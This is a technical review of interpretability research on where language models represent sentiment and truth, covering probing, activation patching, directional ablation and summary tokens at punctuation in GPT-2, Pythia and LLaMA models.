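A probe can also learn how much weight to give each token. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained such probes on Llama-3.2-3B, combining the tokens within each layer and then combining the layers. In the simpler version, each token gets a score $s_i = \tanh(w^\top h_i)$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Compared with fixed pooling across all tokens and layers, this raised accuracy from 94.07% to 95.05% on IMDB, from 92.29% to 94.42% on SST-2 and from 69.18% to 84.58% on Emotion. A larger version, with its own attention heads and about 35 million trainable parameters, reached 95.15%, 95.39% and 87.68%.

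The learned weights in this design cannot single out the token where sentiment is represented. The tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, so one token's weight can be at most about 7.4 times another's, and in a 50-token review no token can get more than about 13% of the total. The larger probe, with 35 million parameters, may be flexible enough to compute the sentiment itself from vectors that encode only the separate words.

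A probe trained on the average of the token vectors is therefore at least as good a choice for classifying reviews as one trained on the last token. But pooling is of little use for finding where a model represents sentiment, because it hides which token supplied the information. Later layers also don't take the pooled vector as input, and a researcher who wants to change the model's behaviour at some token needs to know what the vector at that token contains.

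### Accuracy over the last few tokens

Tak and colleagues probed single token positions. They used short descriptions of events by people who had reported which of 13 emotions they felt, and put each description into a prompt that asked for the emotion as the next word. Across the last five tokens of the prompt in Llama 3.2 1B, probes predicted the emotion more accurately at later tokens. The description's final token was one of these five, and it did not stand out, though the experimenters had suspected it might.

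The prompt tokens after the description add no information about it, so the continued rise must come from how the model processes information it already had. Part of the rise may come from the model preparing its answer. Tak and colleagues kept only examples that the model had classified correctly, so the emotion in the description matches the word the model is about to write. Their probes therefore cannot separate input emotion from output emotion, and this overlap helps the probes most at the last position, where the model produces the answer.

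In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) found that probes read the intensity of pain and pleasure, on a scale from 1 to 10, best slightly before the final token. Google's Gemma-2-9B-it played a game in which it earned points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and one choice also brought a stated amount of pain or pleasure. Every prompt ended with the same request for a single digit, so the last five tokens all came after the pain or pleasure and could draw on the same information about it. Pain and pleasure were perfectly separable at the final token from the first layer on. In the residual stream, the best probe for pleasure explained 64% of the variance in intensity at the final token and 81% at the token before it. For pain, the best probe explained 65% at the final token and 71% at the fourth token from the end.

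These figures are weak evidence. Bianco and Shiller scored each probe on the same prompts they fitted it to. With ten intensities and vectors of 3,584 numbers, a linear probe can fit almost anything, and only the penalty on large weights limits overfitting. The higher figures are also the best of five positions, including the final token, so they could not be lower than the final token's figures. When the prompts gave the intensity in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", the final token did as well as any other position for pleasure. The figures are consistent with the argument that a late vector may hold less information than an earlier one, but confirming it would require testing the probes on new prompts.

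Some properties of a text build up gradually, without any decisive word. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, made copies of one model that differed only in a random steering vector, which they added to a middle layer as each token was generated. They fed the finished texts into the original model and trained a small neural network to tell from a single token's vector which copy wrote the text. The network did little better than chance at the earliest tokens, whether there were 2 copies or 20. Its accuracy at later tokens was much higher, close to that of a majority vote over the whole text.

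The same network was used at all positions, so it might have learned early tokens poorly because its training data contained few of them. But Ardoin and colleagues also measured the angle between each token's vector and the steering vector, which requires no training, and the two became more closely aligned as the text went on. This is probably because each word choice carries a little information about the steering vector, and a token far into the text can include information from hundreds of choices. The sentiment of a long review may accumulate in the same way, whereas in a short one it can change at a single word.

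### Errors and their signs

A probe may detect the sentiment of individual words instead of the whole sentence. In that case, its accuracy is high even in the lowest layers, or its output jumps at "wonderful" and falls again at the next token. The phrase labels in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank can be used to test for this directly, by selecting review sentences in which most of the positive or negative words have the opposite sentiment to the sentence as a whole. A probe that only detects word sentiment will score below 50% on these sentences.

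Punctuation can reveal the label too. If positive reviews end with exclamation marks more often than negative ones, a probe at the last token will beat chance on the raw embeddings, before attention has brought in information from other tokens. Ending every text with a full stop removes this cue. If a probe scores above chance before the word that decides the sentiment, the openings probably predict the labels and need balancing.

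Length is another cue that probes could use, and Ardoin and colleagues controlled for it in a related experiment, where they trained probes to distinguish a model's own news summaries from human ones. The human summaries averaged 26 tokens, and those of one model averaged 44. For Llama-3.1-8B, they repeated the test after converting the text to lower case, removing punctuation and keeping only the pairs of summaries closest in length. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, so length and formatting explained very little of it.

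Prompts built from a template are easier for a probe to classify because a few words separate the classes. Bianco and Shiller trained a classifier on word counts alone and obtained an AUROC of 0.741 after reversing the direction of its scores. That looks too low, because one set of prompts contains the word "pain" and the other "pleasure", which should be enough to separate them perfectly. Perfect separation by a probe on such prompts is therefore not evidence that the model represents anything beyond the word.

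A probe can also classify sentiment more accurately than the model whose vectors it uses. When Di Palma and colleagues asked the 1B model directly for the sentiment of SST-2 reviews, it got 72.1% right, compared with 94.5% for the best probe. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples, so its accuracy doesn't show how accurately the model itself answers.

### Pairs that differ only in the last decisive word

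A small set of constructed sentences would expose most of these errors. Each sentence has the same frame and ends in one of two words:

| Opening | "wonderful." | "dreadful." |
|---|---|---|
| "Everybody found the slow film" | positive | negative |
| "Nobody found the slow film" | negative | positive |

A second version of each sentence replaces "slow" with "lively". The two sentences in each row are identical up to and including "film", so any probe at "film" or earlier must give both the same answer and be right about exactly one. A score other than 50% at these positions points to a mistake in the experiment, such as misaligned positions. Each final word should be a single token, and the test sentences should end in words not used in the training sentences, such as "superb" and "awful", so that the probe cannot rely on memorised words.

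At the decisive word, a probe that reads only word sentiment scores 50%, because "wonderful" appears equally often in positive and negative sentences. If the vector holds the final word and "nobody" as two separate components that add up, a linear probe can get at most three of the table's four cells right. A score well above 75% would therefore show that the model has combined the two, which it must do to represent the sentiment of the sentence.

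Adding a neutral ending, such as "when it opened in June", would show how long after the decisive word a probe can still detect the sentiment, and whether it does so more easily at the full stop than at the tokens in between. People should label the sentences first, since "Nobody found the slow film dreadful." is faint praise. The researcher can also use this set to test a probe trained on ordinary reviews. If the probe scores 90% on the reviews and 50% on this set, it was probably detecting individual words rather than the sentiment of the whole sentence.

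## Testing which positions the model uses: the sentiment experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia

A probe can find sentiment at a token but cannot show whether the model uses it, so in October 2023 Tigges and colleagues changed the vectors and measured the effect on the output. They found that part of the sentiment reaches the output through tokens that have no sentiment of their own, such as commas, full stops and the word "movie". They called this pattern the summarization motif and these tokens summary tokens. They tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and the 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open models from 2023. These models are all small and old by current standards, and *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found that punctuation mattered much more in GPT-2 than in two other models.

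### A sentiment direction computed from adjectives

The simplest prompts all use one template, as in "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Negative versions use words like "horrible" and "hated". The template is filled from eight verbs and 85 adjectives, with 55 of the adjectives used to find the direction and 30 to test it. The next word should match the review's sentiment, such as "great" or "terrible", so the output measure is the average logit of five positive words minus that of five negative words.

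Tigges and colleagues used the vectors at the adjective to find a sentiment direction. Every prompt has the same tokens before the adjective, so these vectors can differ only because of the adjective. This method therefore gives a direction for word sentiment, and further tests are needed to show whether it also represents the sentiment of a whole sentence.

They computed the direction in five ways. Difference in means and logistic regression use the labels. K-means sorts the vectors into two clusters without labels and takes the difference between the cluster centres. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the vectors vary most. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the direction along which patching has the largest effect on the output. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two of these directions was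 between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to a random direction was at most about 0.02.

The causal test was directional patching, which replaces only the component of a vector $h$ along the unit vector $u$ with the component from the opposite prompt's vector $h'$:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot u)\,u + (h'\cdot u)\,u$$

The experiment tested Pythia-1.4b on template prompts with new adjectives and on 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In the table, a shift of 100% means the logit difference moved all the way to its value on the opposite prompt.

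| Direction | Template: shift | Treebank: shift | Treebank: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Difference in means | 73.9% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A direction computed from single adjectives in one template affects how the model classifies phrases from real reviews. The effect is much weaker on these phrases than on the template, and it depends heavily on the method. DAS flips three times as many Treebank answers as the difference in means, the usual steering vector. Each figure is the best result over all layers, so it slightly overstates how well each method works.

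Directions from a layer near the middle of the network transferred best to the Treebank. Tigges and colleagues point out that a feature of the word embeddings alone should work best in the first or last layer, and they speculate that the model forms a more abstract representation of sentiment in between.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Some attention heads at the last token of the template, "is", attend directly to "incredible" and "enjoyed" and copy their sentiment, while others get it through an intermediate token. Tigges and colleagues traced these connections with path patching. Ordinary patching lets a replaced vector affect everything downstream, whereas path patching changes a component's output only in the input to one chosen later component. The researchers started at the prediction and worked backwards, at first keeping only heads that changed the logit difference by at least 5%.

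In the names of the heads, the first number is the layer and the second is the head within that layer. From the start of the prompt to the end, the circuit works as follows:

1. The vectors at the adjective and the verb carry the sentiment of those words. Patching the outputs of attention heads and other components at these two positions had no effect on the answer, so the relevant information seems to come from the word embeddings.
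2. At the second "movie", heads 7.1 and 7.5 attend to the adjective and the verb and add their sentiment to the residual stream of "movie". Head 6.4 does the same more weakly.
3. At "is", heads 10.4, 9.2 and 10.1 attend mainly to the adjective and the verb, while head 8.5 attends mainly to "movie". Head 9.2 attends to "movie" as well. Two weaker heads join them, 11.9 for the sentiment words and 9.10 for "movie".

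These nine heads make up the circuit. The heads that add sentiment to "movie" are in layers 6 and 7, before the heads that read it from there, which are in layers 8 and 9. Patching the residual stream at "movie" also had an effect in layers 8 and 9. The first "movie" in the prompt could not carry the adjective's sentiment, because it comes before the adjective.

The route through "movie" has a small effect. Patching heads 7.1 and 7.5 only where heads 8.5 and 9.2 read their outputs shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%. The vectors at the adjective and the verb mattered more than those at any other position. "Movie" is also the second-to-last token in this template, so the summary forms just before the model makes its prediction. The circuit therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 small stores sentiment over any distance.

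The researchers patched the whole circuit at the adjective and the verb to check how much of its effect depends on the sentiment direction. Patching every dimension flipped 97% of the answers and reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the sentiment direction flipped 58.3% of the answers and reduced the logit difference by 54.8%. A single direction in a 768-dimensional space therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the effect on the logit difference.

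*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025), a later patching study, also located word sentiment at the words themselves. Across 2,000 sentence pairs, patching had a stronger effect at sentiment words than at other words, and in layers 0 to 3 the effect hardly varied with the rest of the sentence. When the sentences differed in context, such as negation or sarcasm, layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects for 13 of 15 kinds of context. This broadly agrees with a circuit that picks up the sentiment of words in its later layers. But Hatua measured the effects with a linear probe on the final layer instead of the model's own answer. Changes in the last few layers pass through little further processing before they reach that probe, which may exaggerate their importance.

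### Testing commas in Pythia-2.8b

The movie template contains only one opinion, so the model never has to distinguish between two. A harder set of prompts describes two people. One prompt begins "Carl hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible," and then says that Jack loves parties and joins them. Both are then invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with "Jack feels very". The measure is the logit of "excited" minus the logit of "nervous". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do this task.

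The comma after "Carl hates parties" can hold Carl's attitude, but the choice between Carl and Jack has to come later, when the last sentence names one of them. The attention patterns fit this. Several heads at the repeated "Jack" and at "feels" attended mainly to the comma after "Jack loves parties", and patching confirmed that two of them, 12.2 and 12.17, relied on it. Later heads at "very" attended to the repeated name and to "feels". The sentiment thus passes through two sets of summary tokens, first the commas and then the words just before the answer.

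Attention patterns don't measure how much of the answer depends on the commas, as opposed to the phrases that end in them. To compare the two, Tigges and colleagues patched the value vectors of the attention heads, taking them from a prompt in which the people's attitudes were reversed, and kept the attention patterns frozen. That means saving every attention weight $a_{ij}$ from the original run and using it again in the patched run. If $v_j$ is the original value vector at the comma and $v_j'$ its replacement, the output of a head at token $i$ then changes by exactly

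$$\Delta o_i = a_{ij}\,(v_j' - v_j).$$

If the attention weights aren't frozen, patching the comma's activation can also alter the queries and keys in later layers, and the model may attend to the comma less. Suppose a head gives the comma a weight of 0.3, and the comma's value is +2 along the sentiment direction, so the comma contributes +0.6. Patching the value to −2 with the weight frozen gives −0.6, a change of 1.2. If the weight also fell to 0.05, the contribution would be −0.1 and the change only 0.7. An experimenter would then underestimate how much the original run relied on the comma.

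Because the attention weights are frozen, this test cannot detect whether sentiment at a comma influences where later heads attend. Freezing also pairs the attention weights of one prompt with the values of another, a combination that no ordinary prompt would produce.

The experimenters compared three patches:

| Values patched | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrases, including the commas | −75% |
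| Phrases only, with the commas held at their original values | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

Holding the commas fixed blocks any route from the phrase through the commas to the answer, so the −38% comes from later tokens that attend to the phrase directly or get its information through other tokens. Patching the commas has just as large an effect, although they have no sentiment of their own. The two separate effects add up to the effect of patching everything. This need not happen in a nonlinear network, and it suggests that the two routes work fairly independently. In line with this, some heads reacted mostly to patched phrases and others mostly to patched commas.

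Distance appears to make summary tokens more important. In another version of the prompts, each preference ends in a full stop, as in "John loves parties.", and irrelevant text about things like a red hat comes after it. Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them:

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
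|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With no inserted text, the full stops had less than a third of the phrases' effect. With 22 inserted tokens, their effect was 15% larger than the phrases'. The trend is steady but based on only four ratios from one model, without margins of error. The ratio could also rise because the full stops gain influence or because the phrases lose it, and these figures don't show which. Tigges and colleagues infer that summaries may become more important as models handle longer texts, but that extrapolates a long way from 22 tokens.

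### Removing sentiment from Treebank reviews

The Treebank offers a stricter test than the templates because real reviews have commas in many places, whereas the templates put the comma where a summary would be useful. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b the reviews with the "Review Sentiment:" prompt and counted an answer as correct if the right label had a higher probability than the wrong one and was among the ten most likely next tokens. They kept only the reviews that the model classified correctly and that contained at least one comma, so accuracy before any intervention was 100%.

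They then used directional ablation to remove the DAS direction in every layer, either at every token or only at commas. As a further check, they replaced the entire vector at each comma with the average comma vector from the dataset. The third column of the table shows their results converted to the share of above-chance accuracy lost, with chance at 50%.

| Removed | Accuracy afterwards | Above-chance accuracy lost | Fall in logit difference |
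|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every token | 62% | 76% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction at commas | 82% | 36% | 18% |
| Everything specific to each comma | 81% | 38% | 17% |
| Random directions at every token | over 99% | under 2% | under 1% |

The paper's abstract reports losses of 76% and 36%. Accuracy can fall by at most 50 points before the model is guessing, so a drop of 38 points is 76% of the possible loss, and a drop of 18 points is 36%. The abstract attributes nearly half of the loss to commas because 18 is 47% of 38. Measured by logit difference, the commas' share is only about a quarter (18% out of 71%).

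The two shares differ because accuracy changes only when an answer flips. Suppose a model classifies ten reviews correctly, two with a logit difference of 0.3 and eight with 4, for an average of 3.26. If ablating the commas subtracts 0.6 from each, the average falls by 18% and the two borderline reviews flip, so accuracy drops to 80%. If ablating every token subtracts 2.3 from each, the average falls by 71%, but only the same two reviews flip, so accuracy is still 80%. The commas would then account for all of the loss in accuracy but only about a quarter of the loss in logit difference. Logit difference is therefore the better measure of how much of the sentiment signal depends on commas, while accuracy better shows how often losing that part changes the answer.

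Neither share is strictly a fraction of a total. If the model keeps the same information at a comma and a nearby noun, removing it from only one of them may do little damage. Removing it at either place could do all of the damage if all of it has to pass through the comma and then a later token. Ablating the direction everywhere except at the commas would help distinguish these cases, but Tigges and colleagues report no such test.

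Replacing the whole comma vector with the average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points, and removing only the sentiment direction lowered it by 18. Almost everything the commas contribute to this task therefore seems to lie along the sentiment direction. The similar drops also make it unlikely that the damage came from setting a component to zero, since the average vector keeps that component at its typical value.

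### What the direction does when added to the model

The steering experiment with the glowing review used this same direction. The opening ended in "I thought the movie was just very". Using a form of steering called activation addition, the experimenters added multiples of the direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small, and had GPT-4 label the completions. The proportion of negative completions rose gradually, and at a multiple of −17 the completions were extremely negative.

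This supports the claim that the direction affects the model's output, but it rests on one prompt, and the next word after "just very" will nearly always be an evaluation. The paper gives the layer and the strength but not which tokens received the vector, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering works better at an early or a late token. The patching results don't show this either. They show that later tokens get sentiment information from commas in an ordinary run, but a researcher can add a vector at any token.

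### Limits of the evidence

The Treebank results cover only reviews that the model answered correctly before any intervention, so an intervention could only lower accuracy, and even harmless noise would have looked harmful. Removing random directions changed almost nothing, which largely rules out noise as the explanation. This is a fairly weak control, however, because a vector usually has only a small component along a random direction, and removing it changes the vector very little.

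A more serious gap is that Tigges and colleagues don't report removing the sentiment direction from an equal number of neutral tokens other than commas, such as "the" or "of". If accuracy also fell by 18 points in that test, the Treebank results would show that sentiment is spread over many neutral tokens and that commas have no special role. The template experiments single out particular tokens, but they use only a few sentence frames, and some may rest on as few as 16 prompts, the size of the subsample the experimenters used when the full set required too much computation.

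DAS may overfit because it learns the direction by maximising the effect on the output for a small set of prompts. Its shift was 109.8% on the template, past the value of the opposite prompt, and fell to 47.0% on the Treebank. Both results are consistent with some overfitting. Patching along a direction learned this way can also put the model into a state that doesn't occur in normal use. The simpler directions are a useful check, and they had smaller effects of the same kind. But the Treebank ablations used only DAS, so they don't show how much accuracy would fall with a difference in means.

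Much of the model's behaviour also remains unexplained. After the experimenters removed the sentiment direction from every token, the model still classified 62% of the reviews correctly and kept 29% of the logit difference, so it must also use information outside that direction. Letting DAS learn more dimensions did not help, as the shift on Treebank phrases fell from 47.0% with one dimension to 42.8% with two and 35.9% with three. Tigges and colleagues suggest that they missed parts of the circuit, that the model spreads sentiment over more components than they examined, or that other components compensate for the damage.

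The experiments concentrated on attention heads, but the feed-forward networks are probably important too. A brief look at single units in GPT-2 small found one in layer 3 that responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and one in layer 6 that responds to "but" after "not bad". Both add to the residual stream along the sentiment direction. Units like these could help turn word sentiment into sentence sentiment, but so far they are only examples.

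### Repeating the experiment for another property

The same design works for any property that affects the model's next-word prediction. For example, the property could be whether a text describes something as safe or dangerous, with prompts like "The bridge looked solid, the guide said. Conclusion: Crossing it is". The dangerous version replaces "solid" with "rotten", and the measure is the logit of "safe" minus the logit of "dangerous".

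1. Build pairs of prompts that have the same number of tokens and differ only in the words that decide the property. Put at least one neutral token, such as a comma, between those words and the answer. Run the model on all of them and record how many it gets wrong before discarding any.
2. Compute a direction at the deciding word with two or more methods, including one that doesn't train on the model's output, such as the difference in means. Test the direction on words that were not used to find it, and on negated sentences, in which word and sentence disagree.
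3. Patch the residual stream at one layer and one position at a time, and plot the change in the logit difference. Any effect before the deciding word points to a mistake in the set-up. Neutral tokens with a clear effect in the middle layers are candidates for summary tokens.
4. Save the attention weights from the original run and freeze them. Then patch the values of the deciding phrase together with the candidates, the phrase alone with the candidates held fixed, and the candidates alone. Repeat this with irrelevant text of several lengths inserted after the phrase.
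5. Move to natural text and remove the direction everywhere, at the candidates only, everywhere except at the candidates, and at an equal number of other neutral tokens. Report both accuracy and logit difference, and include the texts that the model got wrong at the start, since an intervention may correct some of them.

For the bridge prompts, a large effect at the comma in the fourth step would show that the model uses information stored there. If the commas matter no more than words like "the" in the fifth step, the comma is one of many places where that information is available.

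## Whether punctuation and template tokens hold summaries in other models

Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8b reads part of a review's sentiment from its commas, but other models may not. Later experiments tested for summaries at full stops, question marks, articles and the fixed words of a prompt, in models from GPT-2 to LLaMA-2-70B. The results differ between models, and the methods range in strength from swapping a single vector to deleting words from the text.

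### Necessity and sufficiency tests

*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026; 2025 preprint titled *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*) tested GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma-2 2B on RuleTaker. RuleTaker is a collection of small logic puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", with the answers True, False and Unknown. The models got only 27% to 45% right before fine-tuning, so the experimenters fine-tuned them, which raised accuracy to between 93% and 96%.

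The necessity test replaces a layer's output with zeros at every full stop and question mark. If those tokens hold the only copy of something the model needs, accuracy should fall sharply. The sufficiency test zeroes the output at every other token instead. If the punctuation holds everything the later layers need, accuracy should stay high. The punctuation would be sufficient but not necessary if a nearby noun held a second copy of the summary, and necessary but not sufficient if the summary were split between the two tokens.

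Punctuation passed both tests in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. GPT-2's five are its last five, where the question mark passed both tests on its own. The prompt ends with the question, so the question mark is apparently the last token, from which the model makes its prediction. Any last token should pass both tests in late layers, whether or not it is punctuation. Punctuation was not necessary in DeepSeek's last layer, which is hard to explain if that model's prompt also ended with the question mark. Part of the difference between models may therefore come from how their prompts ended.

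The full stops are more informative because they come earlier in the prompt. In GPT-2 they were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4, yet this does not show that they stored a summary. At layer 4, accuracy was high when the experimenters kept only the question mark, so the question mark already held the necessary information. Accuracy fell as they restored more of the other words without the full stops. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens "dilute" the question mark. The full stops were missing in both conditions, so the loss must come from how the restored words affect the question mark when the full stops are absent.

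A third test swapped vectors instead of zeroing them. The experimenters replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one from after "Ben is purple", then asked the model "Is Ben purple?" In DeepSeek, about 20% of answers followed the swapped vector in most layers, but about 60% did at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2 and was very small in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the words of the first sentence lost much of its effect at about the same layer. This is the expected pattern if information moved from the words to the full stop, and it is the paper's best evidence for summaries. It also suggests that DeepSeek uses full stops briefly, which the zeroing tests did not show.

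Chauhan and colleagues speculate that models with shorter context windows rely more on punctuation. But their table lists a window of 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma, so Gemma should rely on punctuation more than DeepSeek, the opposite of what they found. The differences between models may also come from training, since the experimenters updated all of GPT-2's weights but only small added matrices in the other models. Chauhan and Geiger had already reported summaries at full stops in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, but they used the same model and the same puzzles, so their result is little evidence about other models.

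### Recovering context, and deleting tokens from the text

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text one can reconstruct from a single token. They combined the token's vectors from all layers into one vector $e_i$ and trained a copy of the model to write out the preceding words from it. The score is the reconstruction loss,

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i),$$

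and a lower value means that more of the context can be recovered. On Wikipedia text, determiners (words like "the") and punctuation had the lowest average loss in the OPT, Phi and Llama models, while nouns were among the worst. One possible reason is that a noun's vector has to represent the noun itself, which leaves less room for context. Like a probe, this method measures what one can recover and not what the model uses.

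To test the practical importance of these tokens, the experimenters deleted them from the text of two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong-4k hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. They also had GPT-4o delete only those stopwords (common function words) and punctuation marks that it judged safe to remove. The table averages the changes over Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, in percentage points:

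| Deleted | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | −1.1 | −3.9 |
| Articles | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Stopwords | −5.3 | −5.8 |
| Stopwords and punctuation | −6.2 | −7.1 |
| Tokens chosen by GPT-4o | −2.4 | −4.5 |

The models scored only 36% to 43% on the original texts, so some of these losses are large relative to those scores. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that models often store key contextual signals in such filler tokens. But besides removing what the model stored there, deleting a token can change the meaning of the text. It also shifts every later token to a new position and makes the model recompute all the later vectors from a text unlike most of its training data. Accuracy can therefore fall even if the token stored nothing. It can also stay the same when the token did store a summary, because the model may build the summary at another token. Editing the vector at one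 layer leaves the text and the earlier computation unchanged, so the experimenter knows much better what she has removed.

The results show these problems. Determiners were among the tokens with the most recoverable context, yet deleting articles hurt BABILong performance the least, and didn't hurt Llama-3-8B's at all. For Mistral and Qwen, GPT-4o's cautious deletions hurt BABILong performance more than deleting all stopwords and punctuation did. This is hard to explain if the damage comes from lost storage, but GPT-4o may have made mistakes when it rewrote such long texts.

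*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that removing a single token, sometimes one that looked inconsequential, could cut accuracy on a type of query from 100% to zero. The tokens that mattered varied even between queries of the same type, and removing some tokens improved performance. The paper attributes this to models exploiting superficial patterns in the text. A deletion that breaks such a pattern would lower accuracy even if the deleted token held no summary.

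### Template, stopword and content tokens in few-shot prompts

An earlier line of work blocked attention to certain tokens without deleting them. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, gave models four solved examples of a classification task, followed by a new text to classify. They divided the tokens of the examples into template tokens, such as "Answer:", stopwords, which here included punctuation, and content tokens, which were the remaining words of the texts. The model processed all the examples normally, but the new text could attend to only some of these types. It could always attend to the instruction and to the examples' labels. On SST-2, the film-review collection, accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

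| Example tokens left visible | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples given | 50.4 | 90.8 | 84.4 | – |
| Content | 61.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 50.1 |
| Stopwords | 78.1 | 76.8 | 92.5 | 87.2 |
| Template | 82.6 | 93.7 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| Content and stopwords | 61.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 90.8 |
| All | 93.2 | 94.9 | 97.0 | – |

In every model, template tokens alone gave higher accuracy than stopwords or content tokens alone, and they brought Llama 2 13B and Mistral to within about a point of their results with all tokens visible. With only content tokens visible, Llama 2 13B and Mistral scored far lower than with no examples. They had more information than with no examples, so missing information cannot explain the drop. Hiding part of a prompt evidently lowers accuracy in itself, so this kind of experiment may overstate the importance of whichever tokens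 it hides.

The fifth row may reflect a mistake in the masking or the table. It matches the second row exactly for the three older models, and also for OpenLlama 3B and Llama 33B. Five exact ties are unlikely to be chance, especially as stopwords alone did much better. In Gemma 3, the newest of these models, accuracy was still 90.8% with the template tokens hidden, so those tokens were useful but not essential.

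Bai and colleagues also compared hiding the content tokens with deleting them. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy was 5.5 to 17.9 points higher when they were hidden. The template tokens and stopwords have already drawn on the content when it is only hidden, so this gap suggests that these tokens carry some of it forward. Deleting the template tokens brought accuracy down to 0% for every model and task, but it recovered once the experimenters put back the last token of the prompt, which cues the model to write the label. Relying on the deletion alone would therefore have greatly overestimated what the template tokens store.

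These experiments concern what a model learns about the task from the examples. The new review stays fully visible, so the experiments can't show at which of the review's tokens the model gathers sentiment.

### Truth at the end of a statement

The closest parallel to the comma experiments is a test in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) of how LLaMA-2 models judge whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark gave the models prompts ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and measured the log probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the statement true. They patched vectors from the true version into the false one, one layer and position at a time.

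In the 13B model, three groups of vectors had an effect: those at the city name, those at "Canada" and the full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Both versions have the same words in the second group, so any effect there must come from information carried there from earlier in the sentence. The 7B model behaved the same way. The 70B model showed the effect at the full stop for cities but not for statements about the meanings of Spanish words, so even one model may gather a property at punctuation in some sentences and not in others.

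The experimenters then added a truth direction to the middle group. They computed it from statements about cities and their negations, and tested it on the statements about Spanish words. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treats a false statement as true as confidently as it would a true one, or the reverse. In the 13B model, the difference in means scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for true into false, while logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52. A direction computed from likely and unlikely text, with no truth labels, still reached 0.70 and 0.54, so part of the effect may have little to do with truth. In the 70B model, the difference in means scored 0.81 and 0.95, although the patching had found no summary at the full stop for these statements. The added direction may have worked through the statement's last word. Another possibility is that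 a token can respond to an added vector even if the model doesn't normally gather the property there.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why a model would compute such a property. They trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. Knowing whether the text so far is true helps to predict later tokens, and the model learned to separate true from false linearly. Sentiment could be useful in the same way, since a favourable sentence in a review is often followed by another.

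*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses 1,000 interventions to replace single words in a language model's encoding at a full stop. The sentences have forms like "The NOUN VERBed the NOUN", so this work concerns which word fills which role, and sentiment would need a separate test. Evidence about whether punctuation holds summaries of sentiment or truth still comes mainly from the Pythia and LLaMA-2 models of 2023.

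### Stored summary, attention sink or damage

An intervention at a comma may lower accuracy because the comma held a summary, but there are two other possible explanations. One is that the comma was an attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention while contributing little content. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head has to assign attention somewhere even when no token is useful to it. Sinks usually form at the first token, but they can also form at punctuation. Chauhan and colleagues cite work suggesting that sinks help keep the vectors of different tokens from becoming too similar.

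Zeroing a sink can do a lot of harm even though the sink holds no information. Suppose an attention head gives a comma a score of 4 and six other tokens a score of 0 each. The comma then gets 90% of the weight, and if its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If zeroing the comma's vector lowers its score to 0, each of the seven tokens gets 14%. The six other tokens now contribute almost nine times as much as before, so the head adds content that later layers don't normally receive from it.

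The other explanation is damage from unnatural input. Zeros, half-hidden prompts and ungrammatical text can all disrupt a model wherever one applies them. The three explanations predict different results:

| Intervention at the comma | Stored summary | Attention sink | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set its vector to zero | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Swap in the comma vector from a text with the opposite sentiment | Answer moves towards the opposite sentiment | Little change | Little consistent change |
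| Swap only its value vectors, with attention weights frozen | Answer moves towards the opposite sentiment | Little change | Little consistent change |
| Apply the same edit to other neutral tokens | Smaller effect | Smaller effect | Similar effect |

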